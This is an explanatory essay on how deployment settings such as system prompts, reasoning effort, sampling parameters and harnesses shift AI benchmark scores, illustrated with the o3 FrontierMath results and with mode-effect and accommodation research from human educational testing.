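# How deployment settings distort comparisons of AI model capability

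## Why one model has many scores

Companies and researchers compare AI language models mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items) with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. For example, the benchmark GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A model that picks the right option on 158 of them scores about 80%.

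That 80% depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the model itself, much as a car's fuel consumption depends on its speed and load. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of sending identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their public chat websites and through the programming interfaces that developers use. For ChatGPT, the gap between the two routes was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. A buyer who tested one version by each route might have seen no difference between them, or a difference twice as large as the real one.

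Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that turn input text into output text. A deployment setting is anything that affects the model's answers other than its weights and the test items. A model's measured capability is its score on a test under stated settings. People use that score to estimate an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as skill in graduate-level science.

### From a question to a scored answer

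The evaluator's software first inserts the question into a template, which contains instructions for the task and the format of the answer. The resulting text, called the prompt, is what the model receives. Evaluators have no common template. The research group Epoch AI found that four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond each used a different set-up for the same 198 questions.

| Library | System message | Default temperature | Instruction to the model |
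|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | none | 0.0 (models reached through an API) | think step by step |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | depends on the model | 0.5 | think step by step; give the letter on the last line |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | none | 1.0 | give the letter of the chosen option |
| Groq's openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 | give the letter on the last line |

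The model receives the prompt as tokens, pieces of text that range from a character or two up to a word. It then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, according to Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a primer from a team at the AI company Hugging Face. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A reasoning model writes out its working this way before it gives the visible answer. On Claude models, the length limit covers both the working and the answer, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*, so a tight limit can cut the model off before it answers.

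Once the model has replied to a multiple-choice question, a program usually marks the reply by searching it for the chosen letter and comparing that with the answer key. A second language model often marks replies to open questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, treats generating replies and marking them separately in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Marking should be the same for every model in a comparison, but how far to standardise the generating depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

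The marking rule acts after the model has answered, so it is not a deployment setting, but it can still clash with one. Open Evals reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 models scored poorly on a public leaderboard even though they produced correct answers to hard mathematics problems. This happened because their training had tied them to another benchmark's prompt format, and they failed to adapt to the leaderboard's format.

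### The kinds of setting

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or the product places before the user's message, often where the user can't see them. It may be a single line, as in openbench, or much longer.

Verbosity mode is a control or instruction that sets how long the model's visible answer should be. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes one with the values low, medium (the default) and high. Reasoning effort is a control that sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI lists seven values for it, from none to max, though not every model accepts them all. The two controls are easy to confuse, and their labels add to the confusion. Anthropic warns that changing the effort on Claude Opus 5 does not reliably shorten the reply. But at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the control named "verbosity"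 sets the effort of Claude models.

Sampling settings control how the software draws each next token from the model's probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

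The access path is how someone reaches a model, whether through the developer's own API (application programming interface, which lets programs send requests), another company's host, or a chat product such as ChatGPT. Some hosts quantise the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. Although this alters the weights, it makes sense to count quantisation as part of the access path because the customer has asked for the same model by name and may never learn of the change.

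The harness is the software that runs a model on a test. Some sources, including Epoch AI, call it a scaffold. When the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps, the harness also supplies tools such as a web browser and manages context, the record of earlier steps still available to the model.

These categories overlap. A harness brings its own prompts and sampling values, and a chat product may come with a system prompt and a reasoning level that its makers chose. Switching the harness or access path therefore usually changes several settings at once, and finding out which of them changed the score requires further tests.

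### An additive model of the score

A little algebra keeps these influences apart. Let $y_{ms}$ be the score of model $m$ under setting $s$, where $s$ can stand for a whole bundle of choices (this system prompt, that effort level, that host). Then the score is the overall mean, plus a model effect, plus a setting effect, plus a model-by-setting interaction, plus run error:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon$$

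Here $\mu$ is the average score over all the models and settings in the comparison. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average across the settings lies above or below $\mu$, and the setting effect $\beta_s$ is how much setting $s$ raises or lowers scores on average across the models. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is how much setting $s$ raises or lowers model $m$'s score beyond those two effects. The run error $\varepsilon$ is the variation between runs when the evaluator changes nothing. It persists at temperature zero, partly because hosts process requests in batches, which can affect the output.

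*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller version of this model. It has separate terms for the test item, the prompt wording, the temperature and the model, and for pairs of these, including prompt wording with model. It treats different harnesses as different prompts. A single setting term omits that detail but is enough to show what can go wrong when comparing two models. In Messing's simulations, error from prompts and similar choices does not shrink as the number of items grows, and this result applies directly to the simpler model. A longer test therefore measures the score under one setting more precisely but gives no more information about scores under other settings.

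Suppose that two models take the same test under two settings, and ignore run error.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| Model B | 77 | 78 | 77.5 |
| Average | 78.5 | 76 | 77.25 |
| A minus B | +3 | −4 | −0.5 |

A scores 3 points higher than B under setting 1 and 4 points lower under setting 2. The overall mean is 77.25, the model effects are −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B, and the setting effects are +1.25 for setting 1 and −1.25 for setting 2. For A under setting 1, the mean and the two effects add up to 78.25, but the actual score is 80. The 1.75-point difference is the interaction, which shows that A does better under setting 1 than the separate effects predict. The interaction is also +1.75 for B under setting 2, and it is −1.75 for A under setting 2 and for B under setting 1.

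When both models run under the same setting, both scores contain the same $\mu$ and the same $\beta_s$, and subtraction removes them:

$$y_{As} - y_{Bs} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{As} - \gamma_{Bs})$$

Under setting 1 this gives −0.5 + 3.5 = 3, and under setting 2 it gives −0.5 − 3.5 = −4. The setting effect has dropped out, but the verdict still depends entirely on which setting the evaluator picked.

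The figures change again when the settings are unmatched. If A runs under setting 1 and B under setting 2, A is ahead by 2 points (80 against 78). If they swap settings, A is behind by 3 (74 against 77). The setting effect remains in both differences, adding 2.5 points to A's margin in the first case and subtracting 2.5 in the second. The interaction drops out of both because all four interaction terms in a two-by-two table have the same size. With more models or settings, it would generally remain too.

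### Confounders and interactions

A's lead of 2 comes from a confounder, a condition that affects scores and differs between the models, so people mistake its effect for a difference between the models themselves. B is half a point better on average here, but A had the easier setting, which more than made up for that gap. Matching the settings removes this error.

A's lead of 3 under setting 1 is correct and repeatable, and it misleads only if someone assumes it also holds under setting 2, where the order reverses (a rank flip). Matching settings cannot fix this kind of interaction, because both models were already tested under the same setting. The evaluator has to test under more than one setting or know in advance which one matters.

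The average also doesn't show which model is better, because B's half-point lead depends on weighting the two settings equally. For a company that does 90% of its work under setting 1, the weighted scores are 79.4 for A and 77.1 for B.

An evaluator can introduce a confounder by accident. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Opus 5. A script that omits the level therefore tests the two models at different levels of effort, even if the evaluator changes only the model's name. Setting the same level in both requests may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, both accept "high", but Anthropic calibrated the levels differently, so the same setting produces a different amount of thinking on each.

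### How settings stay hidden

Messing calls prompts, temperatures and similar settings "hidden implementation choices". In some cases the company does not disclose them. Chat products add system prompts before the user's message, which plain API requests lack, and providers may route requests to different variants of a model without telling anyone. Because providers generally do not reveal which version produced a reply, Wang and colleagues had to use documentation and product labels to pair each chat product with the closest API model they could identify.

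Settings also change while the model name stays the same. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to reduce verbosity to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it on April 20. Tests run during those four days therefore measured a different setup from tests run a week later. Other changes that spring, including one to the default reasoning effort, reached different parts of the traffic at different times. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

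Default settings are easier to overlook because nobody chooses them at the time of the test. An evaluator who doesn't set the temperature will run GPQA-Diamond at 0.0 with one library and at 1.0 with another, and may not report which value was used.

Even a careful record of settings can be wrong, because a service may accept a value and ignore it. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored the reasoning-effort value in requests to Claude 4.6 and newer models. Temperature and top-p have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, but requests that include them succeed without a warning. Epoch AI found the same kind of fault with gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct effort value from OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who ran only the highest level could not have noticed this from the score and would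 have reported a setting that was never applied.

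## Deciding what the comparison should show

An evaluator has to decide which question the comparison should answer before choosing settings, because settings that are fair for one question can be unfair for another. The evaluator can run every model under the same conditions, give each model the conditions that suit it best, or test each model as its users get it.

Suppose that models A and B take the same test in all three ways, with the same marking, and ignore run error again.

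| Conditions | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: one prompt, effort level and harness for both | 74 | 76 | B wins by 2 |
| Best: the evaluator tunes the settings for each model | 82 | 79 | A wins by 3 |
| Deployed: each model as its product comes | 70 | 75 | B wins by 5 |

All three results are true, because they measure different quantities. Let $s$ be the common setting, $T$ the set of settings that the evaluator tries while tuning, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the settings in which the two products ship. Then the three margins are:

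$$D_{\text{common}} = y_{As} - y_{Bs}$$

$$D_{\text{best}} = \max_{t \in T} y_{At} - \max_{t \in T} y_{Bt}$$

$$D_{\text{deployed}} = y_{A d_A} - y_{B d_B}$$

Only the common margin holds the settings equal. In the other two, the settings can differ between the models, which confounds a comparison of the models alone. But someone buying a finished product also buys its system prompt and effort level, so equalising those would leave out part of what the buyer needs to know.

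### Who needs which answer

Common conditions suit a researcher who tracks progress across dozens of models, or a developer who has a working prompt and wants to know which model to use with it. They also take less work, since one set-up serves every model. But the result depends on the set-up. In the example, the common settings leave A 8 points below its tuned score and B only 3 below, so a reader who takes B's 2-point lead as proof of greater capability gets the order wrong. The lead does correctly predict which model will do better for users, but it understates the margin.

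Testing under the best conditions matters most to people who need to know what a model could do for a determined user. If the question is whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a low score from a poor prompt is misleadingly reassuring. Best-case scores are also useful to a company that plans to spend months building around one model. But a customer who chooses A for its score of 82 and uses it off the shelf will get 70, which is 5 points less than B would have delivered. A's 3-point lead also doesn't show how the models compare under equal conditions, since the evaluator may have been better at tuning A.

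A school or an employer choosing a chat product should ask how it performs under deployed conditions. A test through the API may not show this, as Wang and colleagues found for ChatGPT. The likely mistake in using deployed conditions is to credit the model with the work of the product team. Moving from common to deployed conditions lowers A's score by 4 points and B's by only 1, so 3 points of B's 5-point lead come from how the two companies set up their products. Treating A's score of 70 as its limit would be a worse mistake, because tuning raises it to 82.

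A comparison of models as deployed should also specify the date and the type of user. When OpenAI (2025) released its small reasoning model o3-mini, ChatGPT ran it at medium reasoning effort for free users, while paying users could also choose high.

The same test can sometimes serve different aims. For agents, Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually enough to compare models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. The makers of such a product have already tuned it to their model, so one run can estimate both the model's best score and its score as deployed.

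### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists have long faced a similar choice. In *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, a textbook first published in 1949, Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people do when they try their best, from tests of typical performance, which measure how they usually behave. An arithmetic exam is the first type, and a questionnaire about work habits is the second. Someone can write carefully in an exam but carelessly at work, so the two types of test can give different results without either being wrong.

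Testing models under their best conditions is meant to measure maximum performance, and testing them under deployed conditions is meant to measure typical performance. It is harder to say which of the two common conditions measure. In a human exam, the same quiet room and clear instructions let most people do close to their best, so a single standard procedure can measure maximum performance for nearly everyone. A standard prompt may not do this for models, because an instruction that helps one model can hamper another. The Llama 3.1 models, for example, gave correct answers in a format that the leaderboard didn't expect.

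A person's typical performance often falls short of their maximum because of low motivation or fatigue, while a model's shortfall depends heavily on choices other people made, such as a short time limit or a low default effort. A product update can therefore create or remove the gap overnight.

Elicitation is the adjustment of prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it should bring out the level of performance that matters for the evaluator's purpose, which need not be the maximum, so tests of typical performance need elicitation too. An evaluation of a customer-service assistant, for example, should approximate the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty of the real job. If the test prompt is worse than anything a competent company would deploy, the result will underestimate typical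 performance as well as maximum performance.

### Elicitation and overfitting

The network does not rank the three aims. Its rule that answers be marked uniformly applies to all of them, and only the conditions for generating the answers vary with the aim. It recommends keeping prompts and settings constant when testing how a particular prompt performs with particular models. It also points out that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model can do.

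Elicitation is a series of experiments. The evaluator runs a few items, reads the replies, changes something (clearer instructions, a different answer format, more reasoning effort) and runs them again, either by hand or with another language model proposing the changes. The evaluator may stop too early and underestimate the model, or may overfit by choosing settings that suit the test items but would not help on others.

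Overfitting can bias a comparison when an evaluator tries more prompts on one model than on the other. Suppose that ten prompts are equally good for a model, but luck on the particular test items spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the luck is roughly normal and independent from prompt to prompt, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3.1 points too high on average. With only two prompts, the highest score will be about 1.1 points too high. Trying ten prompts on model A and two on model B, then reporting the best score for each, therefore gives A an average advantage of about 2 points that doesn't reflect any difference between the models.

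The remedy is to choose the settings on some items and report the score on others. The network calls the failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
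- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at until the tuning is finished

These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a larger share of a very large benchmark can be kept for the final evaluation. Splitting a small benchmark makes the reported score much less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the split would leave about 40 to 60 for the reported score. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so for a model that gets 80% right it is 2.8 points on all 198 questions and 5.7 points on 50. With 50 questions, a real 3-point difference between two tuned models would usually be too small to distinguish from noise. An evaluator who wants to compare models at their best needs either a larger benchmark or a second one to tune on.

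### Whether to tune each model separately

Evaluators disagree about whether tuning separately for each model makes a comparison fairer. Supporters argue that a shared prompt may accidentally suit one model's training, because whoever wrote it was probably looking at that model's output. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore leave some models further below their best performance than others.

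Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", a form of overfitting in which the harness is adjusted step by step to raise the score on the test itself. Tuning on separate items from those used for scoring addresses the hill-climbing, but comparison remains difficult because a tuned score also reflects the skill and patience of whoever did the tuning. A laboratory that tests its new model against a rival's has an incentive to work harder on tuning its own, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

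One compromise is to give every model an equal tuning budget and score the result on separate items. The network sets no such budget in its guide, but it asks evaluators to document each change, and readers could use those records to see whether one model got more attention. An equal budget is better than unlimited tuning, but "equal" can mean several things. Ten attempts cost far more on a model that reasons at length than on one that answers at once, so equal attempts and equal spending lead to different tests. An evaluator who has worked with A's earlier versions also starts with a good prompt for A, and giving every model the same number of further attempts will preserve that advantage.

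The size of the budget also matters. Suppose A scores 77 after five attempts and 82 after twenty, while B scores 78 and 79. B leads by one point on the small budget, and A leads by three on the large one. Neither budget is the correct one, and the test measures how good each model becomes for a given amount of work. That may be exactly what a company with two weeks and one engineer needs to know, but it isn't what a safety evaluator needs, because an attacker has no reason to stop after five attempts.

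Equal tuning budgets are therefore a sensible default for comparing models at their best, provided that the evaluator fixes the budget beforehand, starts every model from the same basic prompt and reports scores at more than one point during tuning. Automatic prompt optimisation makes this easier because the same program can run for the same number of rounds on each model, although the program may suit some models better than others. A tuned score is still only the best that the evaluator found, so the model's true maximum may be higher.

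### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of just over 25%, when other models scored below 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI had since released and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) presented this result as worse performance than OpenAI had originally stated, but the two tests had little in common beyond the names of the model and the benchmark.

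| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | just over 25% | about 10% |
| Model | pre-release o3 | released o3 |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's, with a Python tool |
| Compute while answering | "aggressive", amount not stated | apparently up to about 100,000 tokens per problem |

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which describes Epoch's own method, it suggests that the gap might come from a more powerful harness, more computation or the different set of problems, but it could not say how much each contributed.

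The change in the problem set is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower score. A score of 25% on 180 problems means that about 45 were solved. If the larger set kept the earlier problems, those 45 would make up nearly 16% of its 290. Epoch AI also moved ten problems to a public set, but even if all ten were among the 45, the remaining 35 would make up 12%. To score 10%, the released o3 would also have had to fail nearly all of the more than one hundred added problems.

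Computation is a stronger candidate. In the announcement, which Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* transcribes, OpenAI attributed the 25% to "aggressive test time settings", meaning that the model used an unusual amount of computation on each problem. OpenAI's chart had a dark bar at about 7% and a light one at 25%, and the company did not explain the light bar, according to *o3*, a forum post written in response. The post suggests that the dark bar showed results from one attempt per problem and the light bar showed results from taking the most common answer among many attempts. If that is right, Epoch AI's 10% is close to OpenAI's own figure for ordinary use. Epoch AI's token limit may also have held the model back. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million, in November 2025 because newer models kept reaching it, but it is unclear whether o3 had reached it in April.

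The model had also changed, so settings alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the foundation behind another benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, that the released o3 was a different model from the pre-release version and had less computation available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the pre-release version scored 76% on low compute and 88% on high, while the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Part of that drop may reflect training, because OpenAI had trained the earlier version on some of the benchmark's public puzzles. The pre-release version's 12-point gain from low to high compute is easier to interpret, because the main change was an increase from 6 attempts per puzzle to 1,024.

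OpenAI's 25% is best read as an attempt to show o3 at its best, and Epoch AI's 10% as a result under common conditions, using a model that developers could buy. The most misleading comparison was in OpenAI's announcement, which set o3 under aggressive settings against other models at under 2%. In *o3, Oh My*, the blogger thezvi quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI as saying that earlier models such as o1-preview rose from about 2% to about 6% when they had eight attempts and only one had to be correct. Extra attempts would have narrowed the gap with o3 but not closed it.

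Outsiders also had no way to rule out overfitting. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems with solutions that OpenAI would not see. OpenAI's access is not evidence that it tuned o3 or its harness on the test, but a separate evaluation set would have settled the question. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, after which scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar. So neither 25% nor 10% is a sound estimate of how much of this mathematics o3 could do.

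OpenAI's figures for o3-mini isolate the effect of the aim better, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. On 477 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported scores of 39% with an open-source harness, 48.9% in its main chart and 61% with internal tools, all at high reasoning effort. It described the set-up with internal tools as "maximum capability elicitation". A rival that scored 45% with the open-source harness would be 6 points ahead of o3-mini on the same harness, but 16 points behind if compared with OpenAI's highest figure.

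## What human testing learned about administration conditions

OpenAI's three scores for o3-mini came from one model and one set of tasks, but they are not interchangeable. Schools and examination boards face the same problem when some pupils take a test on paper and others on a computer, or some get extra time. Over several decades they have developed rules for such cases and run experiments to measure how much the conditions affect scores.

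### Standard conditions and departures from them

The main guidance for testing in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American associations for education research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). The 2014 edition is still current, but AERA and NCME were consulting their members on a revision in 2026. Members who answered an earlier survey wanted the new edition to cover technology-based testing and AI, according to Zahner, Steedle and colleagues in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*.

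Under the Standards, the developer of a test specifies how to give it, including the instructions, time limit and devices allowed. Administrators follow that procedure, and record and report any departure to whoever uses the scores. Anyone who claims that scores from two versions of a test are interchangeable must supply the reasoning and evidence. NCME defines alternate forms of a test as versions that measure the same thing in the same way, with the same specifications, conditions and directions. Two runs of an AI benchmark with different system prompts don't meet that definition, even if every question is identical.

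Standard conditions are meant to keep influences unrelated to the ability being tested from affecting scores, but sometimes they introduce one. A mathematics test in small print, for example, also tests eyesight. The Standards therefore allow testers to change the procedure for some people when this makes the scores more comparable, as Tindal (2025) explains in *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*.

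Whether scores are comparable also depends on what someone wants to conclude from them. DePascale and Gong (2020), in *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"*, imagine a test given in two versions, one with strict timing and few adjustments for individual pupils, and one with unlimited time and many adjustments. Scores from the two versions are probably not comparable with each other, but each version suits a different claim. The strict one suits a claim about how much algebra pupils can do in an hour, and the relaxed one suits a claim about how much algebra they know.

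DePascale and Gong count the paper and computer versions of a state's reading test as the same test, because the state builds both to one blueprint and reports scores on one scale. They call it a different test if the state later releases the questions and a school gives them whenever it likes. Most public AI benchmarks resemble the released copy, because anyone can run them at any time and under any conditions.

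### Paper and computer

A mode effect is a change in test scores caused by how people take the test, such as on paper or on a computer. In 1993, Alan Mead and Fritz Drasgow combined 159 correlations between paper and computer scores on tests of cognitive ability. They separated speeded tests, which have easy questions and too little time to finish them, from timed power tests, which have harder questions and enough time for most people. After they corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two modes was 0.97 for power tests and 0.72 for speeded tests. The computer therefore hardly changed the order of the test-takers on power tests, but on speeded tests, scores in one mode accounted for only about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

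The likely reason is that a speeded score depends on how fast people enter their answers as well as how fast they work them out. *Equivalence of conventional and computer presentation of speed tests* reports that people taking clerical tests were much faster on a computer. Computer scores correlated highly with paper scores except where the computer version had changed the task.

Average scores can also agree across modes. In *Ability Measure Equivalence of Computer Adaptive and Pencil and Paper Tests*, Bergstrom pooled 20 studies of adaptive tests, in which the computer picks each question based on earlier answers. Most of the studies found averages similar to those on paper. But a high correlation between computer and paper scores doesn't guarantee similar averages. If every pupil scores 15 points lower on a computer, the correlation is still perfect, and anyone comparing this year's computer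 average with an earlier paper average will mistake the change of mode for a decline in ability.

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares the reading, mathematics and science of 15-year-olds across countries. In 2015, 58 countries took it on computers and 15 on paper, which risked distorting the comparison. Jerrim, Micklewright and colleagues (2018), in *PISA 2015*, analysed data from a 2014 trial in Germany, Ireland and Sweden. Within each school, the organisers had randomly assigned pupils, about 3,400 in total, to answer the same questions on paper or on a computer. The computer groups scored lower in all three subjects in all three countries. In science, the gap was 0.25 standard deviations in Germany, 0.11 in Ireland and 0.07 in Sweden. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is about 20 PISA points, which FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison*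 (2018) equates to around six months of schooling.

An earlier comparison found an even larger gap, but its cause was unclear. In 2012, pupils in 32 countries took a paper test in the morning and a computer test in the afternoon, and Shanghai's two averages were half a standard deviation apart. But the tests had different questions, and pupils may have been tired or bored by the afternoon. Random assignment in the later trial removed both confounders.

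### How a bridge study works

A testing programme that changes its conditions can run a bridge study to connect the old scores to the new ones. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, ran one in 2017 when it moved mathematics and reading from paper to tablets. A simple bridge study has five steps:

1. Choose questions that work in both modes, and a sample of the people the test is for.
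2. Assign each person at random to the old mode or the new one, so that the two groups have the same ability on average.
3. Subtract one group's average from the other's to estimate the shift, and calculate its margin of error.
4. Check whether the shift is similar for different questions and different kinds of people.
5. Link the scales, which means finding a rule that converts scores in the new mode into scores in the old one.

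*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several alternatives to random groups. In a single-group design, everyone takes both versions of the test. This needs fewer people because each person is compared with themselves. However, practice and fatigue can carry over from one sitting to the next, so a counterbalanced design has half the group start with each version. When each version is taken by a different group and the groups differ in ability, both can answer a shared set of questions, called an anchor, to measure the difference.

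The simplest useful conversion matches the average and the spread. If $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P$ are the mean and standard deviation on paper, and $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are those on the computer, a computer score $x$ becomes

$$L(x) = \mu_P + \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_C}\,(x - \mu_C)$$

Suppose the paper group averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and the computer group averages 485 with a standard deviation of 95. A pupil who scores 523 on the computer is 38 points above that group's mean, and 38 × 100/95 = 40, so the linked score is 500 + 40 = 540.

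The conversion is only as precise as the study used to estimate it. With 500 pupils in each group, the 15-point shift has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. With 5,000 pupils in each group, the range narrows to between 11 and 19. Every later comparison between the modes is subject to this uncertainty.

PISA needed a more elaborate link, because the computer made some questions much harder and others no harder at all. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the contractor that scaled the results, modelled each pupil's chance of answering question $i$ correctly as

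$$P = \frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad z = a_i\theta + e_i - \delta_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the pupil's ability, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, $e_i$ is how easy it is on paper, and $\delta_i$ is how much harder the computer makes it. ETS also tried a model with the same $\delta$ for every question, which fitted the data clearly worse. Another model, which let the effect also depend on each pupil's skill with computers, fitted slightly better. ETS settled on the version above and identified 61 science, 51 mathematics and 65 reading questions for which $\delta_i$ could be taken as zero. These questions linked the paper and computer scales.

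Jerrim and colleagues checked the anchor questions by scoring the pupils in the trial on them alone. If these questions worked the same way on computer and on paper, the gaps between the groups should have disappeared. The table gives the computer group's score minus the paper group's, in standard deviations, first on all the questions and then on the anchor questions only.

| | Mathematics | Reading | Science |
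|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.14 → −0.09 | −0.16 → −0.08 | −0.25 → −0.19 |
| Ireland | −0.15 → −0.04 | −0.17 → −0.06 | −0.11 → −0.10 |
| Sweden | −0.09 → −0.05 | −0.18 → −0.05 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

The link removed more than half of the gap in reading, but only about a quarter of the gap in German science and hardly any of the gap in Irish science. Between 2012 and 2015, average science scores fell by at least 15 points in both Germany and Ireland. The remaining German science gap is about 19 points, so the move to computers could explain all of Germany's decline. This is only a possibility, because the schools in the trial were not a random sample of the country's schools.

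### When linking fails

Linking works only if both modes measure the same ability. The formula can connect any two sets of numbers, so it could convert shoe sizes into reading scores with the right average and spread, but the results would be useless. For speeded tests, the correlation of 0.72 suggests that the two modes often measure different abilities. No conversion can fix that, because people with the same score in one mode can have very different scores in the other. A university that admits students on linked scores also needs both modes to predict later grades equally well.

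Linking can also fail when the shift differs between groups. In the PISA trial, Irish girls scored 0.31 standard deviations lower in reading on the computer than on paper, while Irish boys scored 0.03 lower. Adding the Irish average of 0.17 to everyone's score would leave the girls 0.14 too low and the boys 0.14 too high. This was one of two clear differences between the sexes in nine comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it. But the main PISA results fit the pattern. Irish girls led Irish boys in reading by 12 points on the computer test, compared with an average lead of 27 points across OECD countries.

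ETS assumed that each question's shift was the same in every country. It defended this assumption by pointing out that pupils' scores under this model correlated above 0.99 with their scores under the model that allowed for computer skill. But even with a correlation of 0.99, a pupil's two scores could typically differ by about 14 points if scores have a standard deviation of 100. If those differences mostly went in the same direction within a country, its average would move by several points, enough to change its rank.

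Even a good link between paper and tablet scores can go out of date. According to Tindal, NAEP could not keep using the same device after it made this link, because the tablets wore out and the manufacturer stopped making them.

### Extra time and other accommodations

Testers sometimes deliberately change the conditions for some people. The Standards call such a change an accommodation if it keeps scores comparable, as large print does for a pupil with poor sight, and a modification if it leaves part of the intended ability unmeasured. The same change can be either, depending on the test. NAEP's current rules let a pupil hear mathematics questions read aloud but not reading questions, because the reading test is meant to measure understanding of written text.

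To tell the two apart, researchers often start from the interaction hypothesis: a fair accommodation removes an irrelevant obstacle, so it should raise the scores of people who face that obstacle and leave everyone else's alone. Testing this takes four averages, for people who need the change and people who don't, each with it and without it:

$$I = (\text{gain of those who need it}) - (\text{gain of the others})$$

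This is the interaction from the additive model of scores, with groups of pupils in place of AI models. Leaving out any of the four averages can give a badly wrong answer. In the 2000 NAEP mathematics test, for instance, fourth-graders with accommodations scored lower than those without. The pupils who received accommodations were probably already behind, so their lower scores don't mean the accommodations did harm.

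Extra time does not pass the strict form of the test, because students in both groups gain from it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Gregg and Nelson, which Tindal summarises, put the gain at 0.90 standard deviations for students with learning disabilities and 0.66 for other students, a positive interaction of 0.24. Some researchers accept this as a "differential boost", in which both groups improve and the target group improves more.

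Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li reviewed 28 studies in 2005 and concluded that an accommodation is not necessarily unfair if other students also gain from it, because the standard conditions may be too strict for everybody. Whether to relax those conditions depends on the purpose of the test. Everyone should have more time if speed is irrelevant, but extra time changes what the test measures if speed is part of the ability being tested.

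A large gain for the target group doesn't prove that the obstacle was irrelevant to the skill being tested. Reading questions aloud raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests, but by only 0.13 on mathematics tests, where other students gained 0.08. The accommodation helped students with disabilities most on reading tests, where it did part of the task being measured.

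### A model that needs its own prompt format

The same reasoning applies to a model like Llama 3.1, whose answers did not fit a leaderboard's format. Suppose model A scores 60 in the leaderboard's format and 72 in the format it learned in training, while model B scores 70 and 71. A gains 12 points and B gains 1, so the interaction between model and format is 11 points. Changing the format also turns B's 10-point lead into a 1-point lead for A.

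If the marking program failed to recognise correct answers that A gave in the leaderboard's format, the format was an obstacle unrelated to mathematical ability, and 72 is the better estimate of A's ability. If both models had gained 12 points, the format would have been too strict for everyone, and the fair response would be to change it for both.

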